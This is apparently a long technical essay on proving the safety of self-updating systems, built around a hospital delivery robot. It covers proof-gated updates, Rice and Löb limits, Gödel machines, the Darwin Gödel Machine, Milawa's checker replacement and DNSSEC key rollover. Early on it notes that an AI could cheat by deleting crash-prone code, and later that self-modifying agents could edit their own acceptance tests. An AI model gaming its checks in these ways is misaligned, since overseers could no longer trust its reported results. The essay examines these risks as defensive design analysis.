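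The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove.

An AI that is allowed to patch a program could cheat by removing any code that might crash. The pipeline therefore penalises patches, logs them for audit, and gives Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. Such a proof would help the hospital's approvers because it could show, for example, that a new filter behaves differently from the old one only for readings above 5 metres.

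When an AI can write proofs this easily, engineers can have it replace a broken proof, so the brittleness of proofs matters less. People still have to decide what to prove, and Lim and colleagues argue that this is now the bottleneck.

A proof that a harness never crashes may not hold for other programs that use the same library. In one invented example, a library reads a stream of bytes in pieces. Its read function should copy no more than the bytes that remain, but it mistakenly limits each request to the stream's total length. The harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. At the start of a stream, the remaining length equals the total length, so the harness never crashes and the proof about it is valid. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream will run 16 bytes past the end.

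Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that turn their input into any permitted sequence of calls to a library, so that a proof covers every program that uses the library correctly. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges, because each proof must cover sequences of any length.

The robot's filter suits the simpler method. A harness could take any reading and any request, call the filter, and deliberately crash if the returned speed violated the claim about the filter. A proof that the harness never crashes would prove the claim. One call is enough because the filter stores nothing between calls. If a later version averaged the last five readings, the harness would have to cover sequences of calls.

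The proofs also depend on a model of the computer. They cover single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors, under a model of Linux. The trusted base includes the Linux model, the harness and Rocq. Support for other processors is in development. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete x86 program. x86 processors are harder to model than RISC-V processors but much more common.

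### Can an algorithm judge every self-modification?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modification, whether a system will remain safe afterward. This objection would apply even if we could easily produce unlimited proofs.

In this argument, a system is a program with unlimited memory, and its safety depends only on its behaviour, which is the output it gives for each input. An update rule turns every program into a successor, and programs with the same behaviour have successors with the same behaviour. The theorem also assumes that a program that never produces any output is unsafe, as is its successor, and that at least one safe program, $q$, has an unsafe successor.

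No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program and its successor have the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe). A checker $D$ that did this could be used to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program $A$ ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

1. Write a program $B$ that runs $A$, ignores the result, and then behaves like $q$.
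2. If $A$ finishes, $B$ behaves exactly like $q$. It is safe and its successor is not, so $D$ answers "different".
3. If $A$ never finishes, $B$ never produces any output. It and its successor are both unsafe, so $D$ answers "same".

$D$'s answer would reveal whether $A$ finishes, so $D$ can't exist. The proof of Rice's theorem (1953) uses the same construction, and the theorem covers every non-trivial property of what programs compute, not only safety. Gumbau Mezquita proves the result about updates by applying Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status.

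But $B$ in step 3 is unsafe from the start, whereas the hospital starts with a version it knows is safe. Gumbau Mezquita states a corollary for this case, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. In one of the paper's examples, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the update removes every output except the one for input 0. This update makes every safe program unsafe, so a checker that always answers "unsafe" is always right.

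The conclusion still holds, as a different example shows. Let $B$ be a speed controller whose input is the number of seconds $n$ since it started. It runs the program $A$ for $n$ steps and returns 500 millimetres per second if $A$ has finished by then, and 0 otherwise. Its output is always below 1000, whatever $A$ is. Suppose the update doubles every speed. The new controller will reach 1000 if and only if $A$ eventually finishes, so no algorithm can decide for every $A$ whether the update is safe.

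Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone could in principle check every state of a real machine with limited memory, but replies that such a check covers only one configuration of a system that keeps changing.

### A gate that is allowed to refuse

A gate can avoid having to decide every case by accepting only updates that arrive with a valid proof, as a receiver of proof-carrying code does. In the doubling example, a supplier who knows why $A$ runs forever can send that reason as a proof. If nobody knows why, the gate rejects an update that may be safe.

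The theorem doesn't apply to such a gate. The gate changes the update rule so that a program's successor is the proposed version if its proof is valid, and otherwise the program itself. If the checker is sound, no safe program has an unsafe successor, so the program $q$ that the theorem requires doesn't exist.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts this reasoning for a similar design, in which a system may make only a small, fixed set of changes. The impossibility "simply does not apply" to that design, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement. Gumbau Mezquita is more critical of gates that require proofs, objecting that the system can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex, that it has to halt after each change while the verifier works, and that checking each new version gives "no general guarantee of correctness".

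The complaint about complex proofs is right, and this complexity is the main drawback of refusing unproven updates. The robot doesn't have to halt, because it can keep running version 1 while the checker tests version 2. If a sound checker accepts a proof about version 2, then version 2 has the proven property. The last objection doesn't change this, because it applies to a verifier that has to judge every update.

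The paper also argues that a chain of certificates, one for each version, "never composes into a single certificate of persistence". This is true if each certificate covers only the current version's behaviour. The chain's induction works because each proof also covers the update routine, but it holds only while the checker stays the same. A system that replaces its checker runs into Löb's theorem, which limits what a proof system can prove about its own soundness.

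Rice's theorem guarantees that the gate will reject some safe updates, but these may not be updates that anyone wants to make. Engineers usually have a reason to believe that their program works, and they can often turn that reason into a proof. The xv6 project proved its kernel again after all 26 updates. The gate would reject many more safe updates if it required proofs about the planner itself, because nobody can state precisely what a good planner does. It would probably reject almost every retraining.

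Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate of safety only if its behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general. The robot is a counterexample to the claim that behaviour must stop changing, since its planner behaves differently every week and the speed limit stays proven. The same proof would hold even if the planner were a general intelligence. The paper's conclusion is more convincing for properties that no boundary can enforce, such as honesty.

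The paper also rejects having one AI supervise another. A supervisor that could fully predict a general AI would also be a general AI and need its own supervisor. A proof checker avoids this regress because it only has to check a finished proof, not predict the system.

### Gödel machines

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-improving program that must prove a change to its code is useful before making it. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine's code, together with a proof that running it now would give higher utility (total expected reward over the rest of the machine's life) than leaving the code alone. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its code, including the searcher.

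The proof has to show that changing the code now is better than continuing to search, because leaving it alone keeps the option of finding a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that each accepted rewrite is the best available, relative to the machine's axioms and resources. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, its initial program, its rewards and whatever is known about its environment. A false axiom about the environment would do the same damage as a false claim about the robot's sensor.

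Proving that a rewrite is beneficial doesn't show that it is safe. If the robot's rewards counted deliveries but not injuries, a rewrite that made it faster and more dangerous could still be proved beneficial. Proving benefit is also much harder than proving that the robot obeys a speed limit, because benefit depends on everything that might happen over the rest of the robot's operating life.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove, but this doesn't trouble him because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But people often improve things by trying changes they can't prove will help.

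### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that tests each change to itself instead of proving that the change is beneficial, because they consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. The system is a coding agent made of a fixed language model and a Python program that gives the model tools and instructions. The agent can edit the Python program.

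The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

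After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The archive was useful because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents. The system did worse in comparison runs where it always built on its latest version or where the original agent made all the changes.

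Some of the gains carried over to another model and another benchmark. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which is good evidence that it had not merely adapted to one benchmark.

A test score is a weaker link than a proof because it covers only the cases tested. Suppose a rewritten speed filter fails at one of 10,000 possible readings. A thousand random tests would miss the fault 90% of the time, but no valid proof could show that the filter works on every reading. Gumbau Mezquita constructs an extreme case in which each new version behaves correctly on every input tested so far and wrongly on all others, so the system scores 100% after every update but is never safe. Gumbau Mezquita doesn't suggest that this is likely to happen by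 accident.

Choosing the agent with the highest score makes the problem worse, because some agents score high partly by luck. Zhang and colleagues tested Polyglot agents on at most 50 tasks during the search, and the best one scored 38.0%. The same agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark, and luck probably explains much of the difference.

A benchmark score also isn't a reason to trust the next update, because it isn't evidence about the update routine. Zhang and colleagues instead rely on what they call a key assumption, that an agent better at solving coding tasks is also better at modifying itself. Even if that's true, it concerns the agent's ability, not its safety. They warn that if the benchmarks don't measure safety, the process could amplify misalignment over successive generations. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, kept the full lineage for review, and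 found no harmful behaviour.

The agents also couldn't change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Later systems have changed other parts of the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure for a whole family of descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains. If a system could also edit its own acceptance test, passing that test would no longer count as evidence.

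The hospital could use this kind of search to improve the planner, because the proof of the speed limit holds for every candidate. It should keep some trial journeys out of the search and use them only once, to test the winning candidate, because the search scores will overstate its performance.

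## Replacing the proof checker itself

The chain's guarantee has so far depended on a proof checker that never changes. Suppose the hospital's checker accepts only the most elementary steps of reasoning and takes nine hours to check the proof for a new filter. A supplier offers a checker that treats a whole calculation as one step and finishes in three minutes. If the new checker accepts even one false proof, it could approve a filter without a speed limit, or an update routine that approves anything. The hospital therefore needs evidence about the new checker before installing it, and under the chain's rules only the slow checker can check that evidence.

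Running both checkers on the hospital's old proofs is a sensible test, but it doesn't cover the new proof an attacker would write. Having the new checker verify itself isn't enough either. Davis (2009), in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, compares that to asking someone "Do you ever lie?" Davis instead had the old checker verify a proof about the new one, and ten such replacements turned a small checker into a full theorem prover called Milawa.

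### Milawa's eleven levels

A theorem prover searches for proofs as well as checking them. Milawa is a simplified version of ACL2, a prover that engineers have used to verify processors. Its starting point, Level 1, is a checker of about 800 lines in the programming language Lisp. A proof is a tree of steps, each of which gives a formula and names the rule that justifies it. Level 1 has a short function for each rule and checks every step with the function for the rule it names. Another 900 lines read commands and keep the list of definitions and theorems, so the whole kernel has 1,700 lines.

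Proofs in such small steps are long. Even getting from "$A$ or $B$" to "$B$ or $A$" takes three lines:

1. $A \vee B$, which we already have.
2. $\neg A \vee A$, which the logic allows for any formula.
3. $B \vee A$, by a rule that combines $A \vee B$ and $\neg A \vee C$ into $B \vee C$.

Level 2 accepts this swap as a single step. It also accepts 25 other shortcuts, one of which replaces eight Level 1 steps. Level 7 can split a problem into cases in one step, Level 10 can simplify a formula with conditional rules, and Level 11 can run a whole proof strategy.

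A command called "switch" replaces the current checker. Before obeying it, the kernel requires a proof, which the current checker must have accepted, of a formula called the fidelity claim. Leaving out the lists of axioms and definitions, the claim is

$$\forall x:\ \text{New}(x) \Rightarrow \exists p:\ \text{Level1}(p) \,\wedge\, \text{conclusion}(p) = \text{conclusion}(x).$$

In words, whenever the new checker accepts $x$, there is a Level 1 proof $p$ of the same formula. The claim always compares the new checker with Level 1, even when Level 10 checks the claim about Level 11.

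To prove such a claim, Davis wrote a function for each shortcut that expands it into Level 1 steps. For the swap, the function takes a proof of $A \vee B$ and adds lines 2 and 3. Davis then proved that, for every suitable input, the result is a well-formed proof that ends in $B \vee A$ and that Level 1 accepts. This shows that a full proof always exists, without anyone having to write it out.

Once Level 1 has accepted the claim about Level 2, Level 2 can check the claim about Level 3. Because Level 2 is faithful, the claim about Level 3 also has a Level 1 proof, even if that proof would be too large to build. The same reasoning applies to each level up to Level 11.

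Milawa's most advanced strategies produced most of the proofs before anyone had verified the strategies themselves. This was harmless because the lower levels checked every proof, just as someone who receives proof-carrying code from a stranger checks the proof that comes with it.

Proving the claim about Level 2 took 4,188 theorems, about four-fifths of them general groundwork, and their proofs fill 1.7 gigabytes. All the levels together took 13,563 theorems and 8.4 gigabytes. Davis needed the intermediate levels because a direct proof about Level 11 in Level 1 steps would have been far too large for the computers available. Davis also proved two lemmas again at each level, which shows how the levels affect proof size. Sizes are in millions of cells, the pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

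| Level | Easier lemma: size | Time to check | Harder lemma: size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,681 | 3.2 hours | Ran out of memory | – |
| 2 | 441 | 49 minutes | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 4 | 62 | 7 minutes | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| 7 | 36 | 6 minutes | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 9 | 76 | 50 seconds | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | 0.8 | 13 seconds | 27 | 3 minutes |

A fault in the computer or its software could have made any of these checks go wrong, so Davis tried to run the complete set on 18 combinations of computer and Lisp system. Eleven runs finished, taking from 19 hours to 13 days. The other seven crashed or ran out of memory, but none of the 18 rejected a proof. Anyone can repeat the runs, since *Milawa*, the project's web page, gives the system's location in ACL2's public libraries.

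### A proof of soundness from another system

All this reduces trust in Level 11 to trust in Level 1, which at first rested on people reading the code and an informal argument for the logic. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, added a machine-checked argument. They used the separate prover HOL4 to establish three things:

- Milawa's logic proves only true formulas.
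- The kernel follows that logic, whichever checkers it has installed with "switch".
- A Lisp system called Jitawa runs the kernel correctly.

Davis and Myreen wrote Jitawa for this purpose, because ordinary Lisp systems include tens of megabytes of unverified source code. Jitawa has about 8,200 verified machine instructions and about 400 lines of unverified C and assembly. The combined theorem is that Milawa, running on Jitawa, either stops with an error message or prints only true formulas. A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy this theorem, so they ran the whole sequence of levels on Jitawa. The run took five days and finished without an error. They estimate that Milawa and Jitawa together took around four person-years.

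The proof exposed two minor bugs in the kernel. Neither seemed to allow a false theorem, but both had appeared in the printed dissertation, and many careful people had read the code without noticing them. A hospital that plans to trust a checker because it is short enough to read could miss bugs in the same way.

The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but the kernel runs a Lisp program. If the two differed, the claim could be true of the function without applying to the program. Milawa's kernel creates both from the same definition, and the HOL4 proof also shows that they agree whenever the program returns an answer.

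Davis and Myreen's result still depends on much the same things as CakeML's verified checkers, including HOL4 itself. So the outside proof moves the trust to a system that other people use and test for their own reasons.

### Löb's theorem

HOL4 could prove Milawa's logic sound because HOL4's logic is stronger. Milawa couldn't have done it alone, by a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $T$ be a theory that includes basic arithmetic, which is enough to express facts about its own proofs, and let $\Box\varphi$ mean "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Löb's theorem is

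$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

It follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

1. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$, and add "not $\varphi$" to $T$ as an axiom.
2. The enlarged theory proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$.
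3. But $T$ fails to prove $\varphi$ exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. "Not $\varphi$" therefore contradicts $T$, which means that $T$ proves $\varphi$.

A theory $T$ can prove $\Box\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$ only for formulas $\varphi$ that it proves anyway. If $T$ is consistent, it doesn't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove "if $T$ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". It therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

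John Harrison met this limit when verifying the prover HOL Light. Davis and Myreen recount that he proved its ordinary logic consistent using a version of that logic with an added axiom. In a separate proof, he used the ordinary logic to show that a version with one axiom removed was consistent. Both proofs used a stronger logic than the one they proved consistent.

### Agents that build successors

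In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found that the same limit obstructs an agent that tries to build another agent like itself. They call agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose a parent agent takes an action only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe. It now considers building a successor that follows the same rule with a theory $T'$. The parent can't go through the successor's actions one by one, because a successor is mainly useful if it can work out things that the parent hasn't. So the parent has to reason in general terms:

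1. The successor will take an action $b$ only if $T'$ proves that $b$ is safe.
2. If $T'$ proves that $b$ is safe, then $b$ is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes is safe.

The parent must prove line 2 in its own theory $T$, for every possible $b$. If $T'$ is the same theory as $T$, then by Löb's theorem the parent can do this only if $T$ already proves that every possible action is safe, including driving at full speed into a patient. A sound theory can't prove that, so the parent can't approve a successor that uses the same theory.

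An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let $T_{k+1}$ be $T_k$ with extra axioms stating that whatever $T_k$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_{k+1}$ can prove line 2 for a successor that uses $T_k$. That successor can approve one that uses $T_{k-1}$, and so on, with each generation using a system one step weaker. If an agent started with $T_{52}$ and replaced itself every week, its descendant a year later would be using $T_0$. That descendant could still prove single actions safe, but by this reasoning it couldn't approve a successor that also uses $T_0$.

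Writers on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion, call the inability to form this kind of trust the Löbian obstacle. Starting with a larger number delays the end but doesn't prevent it. Limiting the length of agents' proofs doesn't remove the difficulty either, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for bounded proofs.

### Why Milawa can continue

Milawa went through ten replacements without losing any strength, because its kernel requires a different kind of proof. Writing $\text{New}(\varphi)$ for "the new checker accepts a proof of $\varphi$", the two requirements are

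$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Milawa's kernel:}\quad & \text{New}(\varphi) \Rightarrow \Box\varphi\\
\text{The parent agent:}\quad & \Box\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi
\end{aligned}
$$

Milawa's requirement compares two programs, and an ordinary theory can prove it. Any formula the new checker accepts must be provable in the old logic, which doesn't make the formula true. The full fidelity claim covers every possible list of axioms, including false ones, so it can't imply that the theorems are true. All eleven levels prove the same formulas, and Davis could have added a hundred more without weakening the logic.

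When the kernel executes "switch", the current checker has already accepted a proof of the fidelity claim, and the kernel then acts as if the claim were true. No theorem of Milawa's logic justifies this step from "proved" to "true" in general, so the trust must come from outside the logic. Davis wrote the step into the kernel, and the reason for accepting it is that people judged the logic to be sound, and the logic was later proved sound in HOL4.

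Someone has to judge that the logic's axioms are true. This is a stronger condition than consistency, so it isn't enough that no one has found a contradiction. For example, if a theory $T$ is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "$T$ is inconsistent". An inconsistent theory proves every formula, so the enlarged theory proves that every formula has a proof in $T$. It therefore proves that every checker is faithful, and a kernel built on it would install a checker that accepts anything.

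The hospital's chain avoids Löb's theorem in the same way. The proof for version 2 has to show that its update routine will run the approved checker, identified by hash in the update record, before installing anything. It doesn't have to show that the checker is sound, because the hospital judged that when it accepted the root.

### Ways round the obstacle for agents

An agent can copy this arrangement if its designers change what it must prove about its successor. The parent proves that the successor will act only on safety proofs in $T$ and will hold its own successors to the same rule, rather than proving that all the successor's actions will be safe. A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* proposes this and asks whether it is too severe a drawback that the agents could never improve their basic logic.

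The drawback hardly matters for a delivery robot. An agent that wants safety itself, and not merely proofs of it, has a more awkward problem. It would know that each of its successor's actions will have a safety proof in $T$, but by Löb's theorem it couldn't conclude in $T$ that the actions will be safe. Its designers, who believe that $T$ is sound, have to draw that conclusion for it.

Another proposal, parametric polymorphism, replaces the descending series of theories with a single theory containing a number $\kappa$ whose value is left open. An extra axiom states that if $\kappa$ is above zero, whatever the theory proves is true with $\kappa - 1$ in place of $\kappa$. Parent and successor can then use the same theory. In the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one participant suspected that the line of successors would still end when some agent discovered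 that $\kappa$ was too small. The reply was that these agents never discover anything about $\kappa$ and can always build a successor. But their conclusions take the form "if $\kappa$ is more than 7, this action is safe", and dropping the condition requires a judgement from outside the theory.

A third approach replaces proof with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the paper, an agent that maximizes expected utility trusts its later self if, given the chance to modify that later self, it wouldn't prefer to. The paper presents its results as mathematical sketches.

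Demski and colleagues consider agents that follow updateless decision theory, meaning that an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations together. They assume that the environment is fair, so only the agent's outward behaviour affects its utility. Any plan that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because no real agent could work out all its future responses in one calculation, and because the agent never has to reason about a later self it can't predict.

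In the other version, the agent chooses one response at a time, so it may fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from the paper, an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other choice is green with probability $q$, green is worth $10q$ dollars and red is worth $5(1-q)$. If $q < 1/3$, it presses red, and it would gain from becoming an agent that plans both choices together.

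Demski and colleagues can rule out such cases by assuming that the agent never falls into such a trap, but they call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and look for weaker ones. The main replacement, "faith in joint argmax", is the assumption that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a later choice to whatever turns out to be jointly best as by fixing both choices now. This requires the agent to be right about how its later self will choose. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, shows that an error in this belief passes into the final result without growing, but adds that this doesn't guarantee tiling.

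The probabilistic approach avoids Löb's theorem, but it relies on assumptions about the agent's opinion of itself that nobody has yet shown a real system to satisfy. It also concerns whether the agent wants to change itself, while the hospital needs to know whether the agent is safe. An agent that does not want to change itself may still be unsafe, and an indifferent one may change itself anyway. The approach also does not produce anything like a proof that a gate could check before an update.

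### Choosing which replacements to allow

| Change | What the old checker can establish | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each new proof, one at a time | The original logic and program |
| Faithful replacement | Everything the new checker accepts has a proof under the old rules | Whether the installed program is the one in the fidelity proof |
| Stronger logic | In some cases, that the new logic is consistent if the old one is | Whether the new axioms are true |

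A fixed checker is the simplest choice, and the hospital should keep it as long as it can. The checking happens on a server before anyone signs the update record, so nine hours is manageable for a weekly update. The supplier can also shorten the proofs or divide the filter into smaller parts.

If the proofs outgrow the checker, the next choice is a faithful replacement. The hospital should demand a proof of fidelity and also test the replacement on all the old proofs. Davis and Myreen point out that a checker that rejects everything would be safe to install but useless. On the robot's chain, it would also block every later update, including the one to remove it. The approvers therefore need a way to restore the old checker without relying on the new one.

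Repairing a bug in the checker is a special case because the faulty checker's approval of its replacement cannot be relied on. Suppose the hospital's checker has a fault like those that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026. Anyone who knows the fault can make the checker accept a fidelity claim for any replacement. A replacement that is faithful to the faulty program may also inherit the fault. The evidence for a repair therefore has to come from people and from independently written checkers.

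A stronger logic is the last resort, and a speed filter that uses only whole-number arithmetic is very unlikely to need one. If the hospital does adopt one, it is choosing a new trust root and should inspect the new axioms as carefully as it inspected the first checker. The approvers should sign that decision as a separate log entry, with the axioms written out. That way, an auditor who doesn't accept the new axioms can still rely on the chain up to that entry.

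## Replacing keys and cryptographic algorithms

A hospital can keep using a proof checker that still handles its proofs, but it can't use the same signing keys forever. Staff leave, thieves steal keys, and mathematicians find faster ways to forge signatures. If the robots stay in service for twenty years, the hospital will have to replace every key it started with, and probably the signature algorithm too.

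Suppose each robot stores one root key, which the hospital uses only to sign the current list of approvers' keys. When the chief engineer leaves, the hospital signs a new list. Replacing the root key itself is harder, because there is no higher key to sign the new one.

### A planned rollover

In a planned rollover, the old root key signs its successor. The internet's Domain Name System (DNS) went through the main step of a public rollover in October 2026. DNS translates website names into the numbers that computers use, and servers called resolvers look the names up. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers, which resolvers check by working down from a single root key. IANA manages that key on behalf of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. Most of the dates below come from IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, and the last comes from its *Key Signing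 Ceremonies*.

| Step | Purpose | Date for the DNS root |
|---|---|---|
| Create the new key | It exists long before anyone needs it | 26 April 2024 |
| Publish it with the old key's signature | Resolvers learn of it from a key they already trust | 11 January 2025 |
| Start trusting both keys | Resolvers can check signatures from either | From 10 February 2025 |
| Switch | Only the new key signs | 11 October 2026 |
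| Revoke the old key | Resolvers stop trusting it | Due 11 January 2027 |
| Stop publishing the old key | The list becomes short again | Due 22 March 2027 |
| Delete the old private key | Nobody can steal it later | Due 29 April 2027 |

The month between publication and trust comes from RFC 5011, the standard for updating such keys automatically. According to *Rolling the root key* (2026) by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, a resolver must wait at least 30 days and receive the new key in at least two validly signed lists before it trusts the key. The delay protects against someone who has stolen the old key and uses it to introduce a false successor. If the resolver receives a genuine list without the false key during those 30 days, it discards the false key. The thief would therefore have to control everything the resolver received about the root for a month.

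The overlap lasted much longer than 30 days because many resolvers don't update themselves. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) explains that they need a software release or a person to edit a file, which can take months or years. The hospital would have the same problem with a spare robot that spent the whole overlap in a storeroom, because the robot would trust only the old key when staff switched it on again.

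IANA also has to keep the old private key for a while after the switch, because a resolver accepts the revocation only if the old key has signed it.

### After a theft or a loss

This works only while the old key is secure. Anyone who steals the private key can sign a different successor, and a robot that has only the old key to check signatures against can't distinguish that successor from the genuine one.

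IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) gives different procedures for a stolen key and a lost one. After a theft, IANA would publish an interim key within 48 hours and hold a ceremony for a permanent one within 90 days. It would revoke the stolen key, and in favourable circumstances resolvers could still learn the new one automatically. After a permanent loss, nobody could use the lost key to sign its successor or its revocation. The root would have at least 33 days of pre-made signatures, and IANA would give operators at least 30 days' notice to add a new key by hand. A resolver whose operator missed the deadline would stop working.

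In the worst case, the only remaining option is a second channel that doesn't depend on the old key. At the hospital, a technician would visit each robot with the new key and compare the key's hash with a printed copy from the safety office.

A standby key can make such visits unnecessary. IANA now plans to publish each new key about two years before using it, which would also let it switch early in an emergency. The hospital could give every robot two root keys from the start and keep the second private key in another building. If only a key's own signature can revoke it, a thief with the first key can't revoke the second. The hospital could also require signatures from two of three keyholders to change any root key, so that a thief with one key couldn't make the change and the other two holders could replace the stolen key.

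IANA's plan also counts a broken algorithm as a compromise. A standby key that uses the same algorithm doesn't help then, because the attack works on both keys.

### The DNS root key change of October 2026

DNSSEC is a good large-scale test of the halt rule, since a resolver that checks signatures doesn't pass on an answer it can't verify. ICANN warned in July 2026 that a network whose resolver lacked the new key would suffer "total DNS resolution failures". APNIC estimated that about 35% of the internet's users depended on resolvers that check signatures.

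The operators had done this only once before. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) recounts that the first change was due in October 2017. Shortly beforehand, some resolvers began reporting which keys they trusted, and the reports were contradictory. ICANN and Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, postponed the change for a year. During that time they contacted software developers who had forgotten to include the new key and operators whose resolvers apparently lacked it. The change went ahead in October 2018 with a few disruptions.

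ICANN planned to change the key every three years after that. The pandemic disrupted the ceremonies, and IANA then abandoned a key it had made in 2023, because the hardware protecting it was no longer supported. The second change came eight years after the first. APNIC argues for regular changes partly because operators need the practice.

The new key had been in the root zone for 21 months when ICANN switched to it at 14:00 UTC on 11 October, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, which runs Japan's national domain. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of affected systems.

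Failures didn't all appear at once, because resolvers may keep an old list of keys for up to two days. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found that Google's public resolver was still returning the list signed with the old key on the Monday morning after the root zone's key was switched on Sunday. The newsletter reported no known major disruptions, but it cited an administrator who said that mail servers on Ubuntu 22.04 or older had stopped resolving signed names, leaving emails undelivered.

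The best-documented failure is in one home router. *ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) describes tests of an ASUS model the day after the switch. Reddit's main page loaded, but its images didn't, because they come from other addresses that the router failed to resolve. The same lookups worked through Cloudflare and Google, and also through the router when the query turned off the signature check. The router had the latest firmware, dated 31 August 2026, which contained only the old key.

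The router's DNS software relies on the maker to supply new root keys instead of learning them itself. ASUS released this firmware more than 19 months after IANA published the new key in the root zone, so a longer overlap might not have helped. Niiranen tested only one model, with signature checking turned on. Related public source code suggests this checking is off by default. Owners of other routers reported similar faults, but nobody has a reliable count.

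### Why nobody could see who was ready

Two measurements of readiness before the switch differed widely. Wessels and Arends found that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their trusted keys to the root servers had the new key. APNIC measured users and found in April 2026 that fewer than 20% of those behind checking resolvers appeared to have it.

The first figure leaves out resolvers that don't send reports. It also counts a resolver on one person's laptop the same as one that serves millions, so 5% of resolvers could serve very few people or very many.

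APNIC's method used online advertisements that made people's browsers look up specially chosen names. A resolver that supports the test deliberately fails some of these lookups, depending on which keys it trusts. But after a failure, the software that asked may try another resolver, and if that one doesn't support the test, the signal disappears. When APNIC added one more name to the test on 20 April, the share of validating users who seemed to have the new key fell from 17% to 12%. For another 7%, the test indicated that the new key wasn't trusted.

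Taken literally, 7% of the 35% of users behind checking resolvers is about 2.5% of all internet users. Nothing on that scale seems to have happened in October. Some of those resolvers may have acquired the key by then, but the measurement was probably wrong about many of the others. APNIC had written "We just don't know" about its own data in May.

The signals are just as unreliable after a change. ICANN reports that in the first rollover, reliance on the revoked key seemed to fall and then slowly rose again. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still hold that key seven years after its revocation. ICANN therefore will not use such signals to decide when to end a phase of the next rollover.

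The hospital's task is much easier because it owns all twelve robots. Each robot can include the hashes of its trusted root keys in an attested report, so the hospital can delay the switch until every robot, including the one in the storeroom, has confirmed the new key.

### Secure Boot certificates that expire quietly

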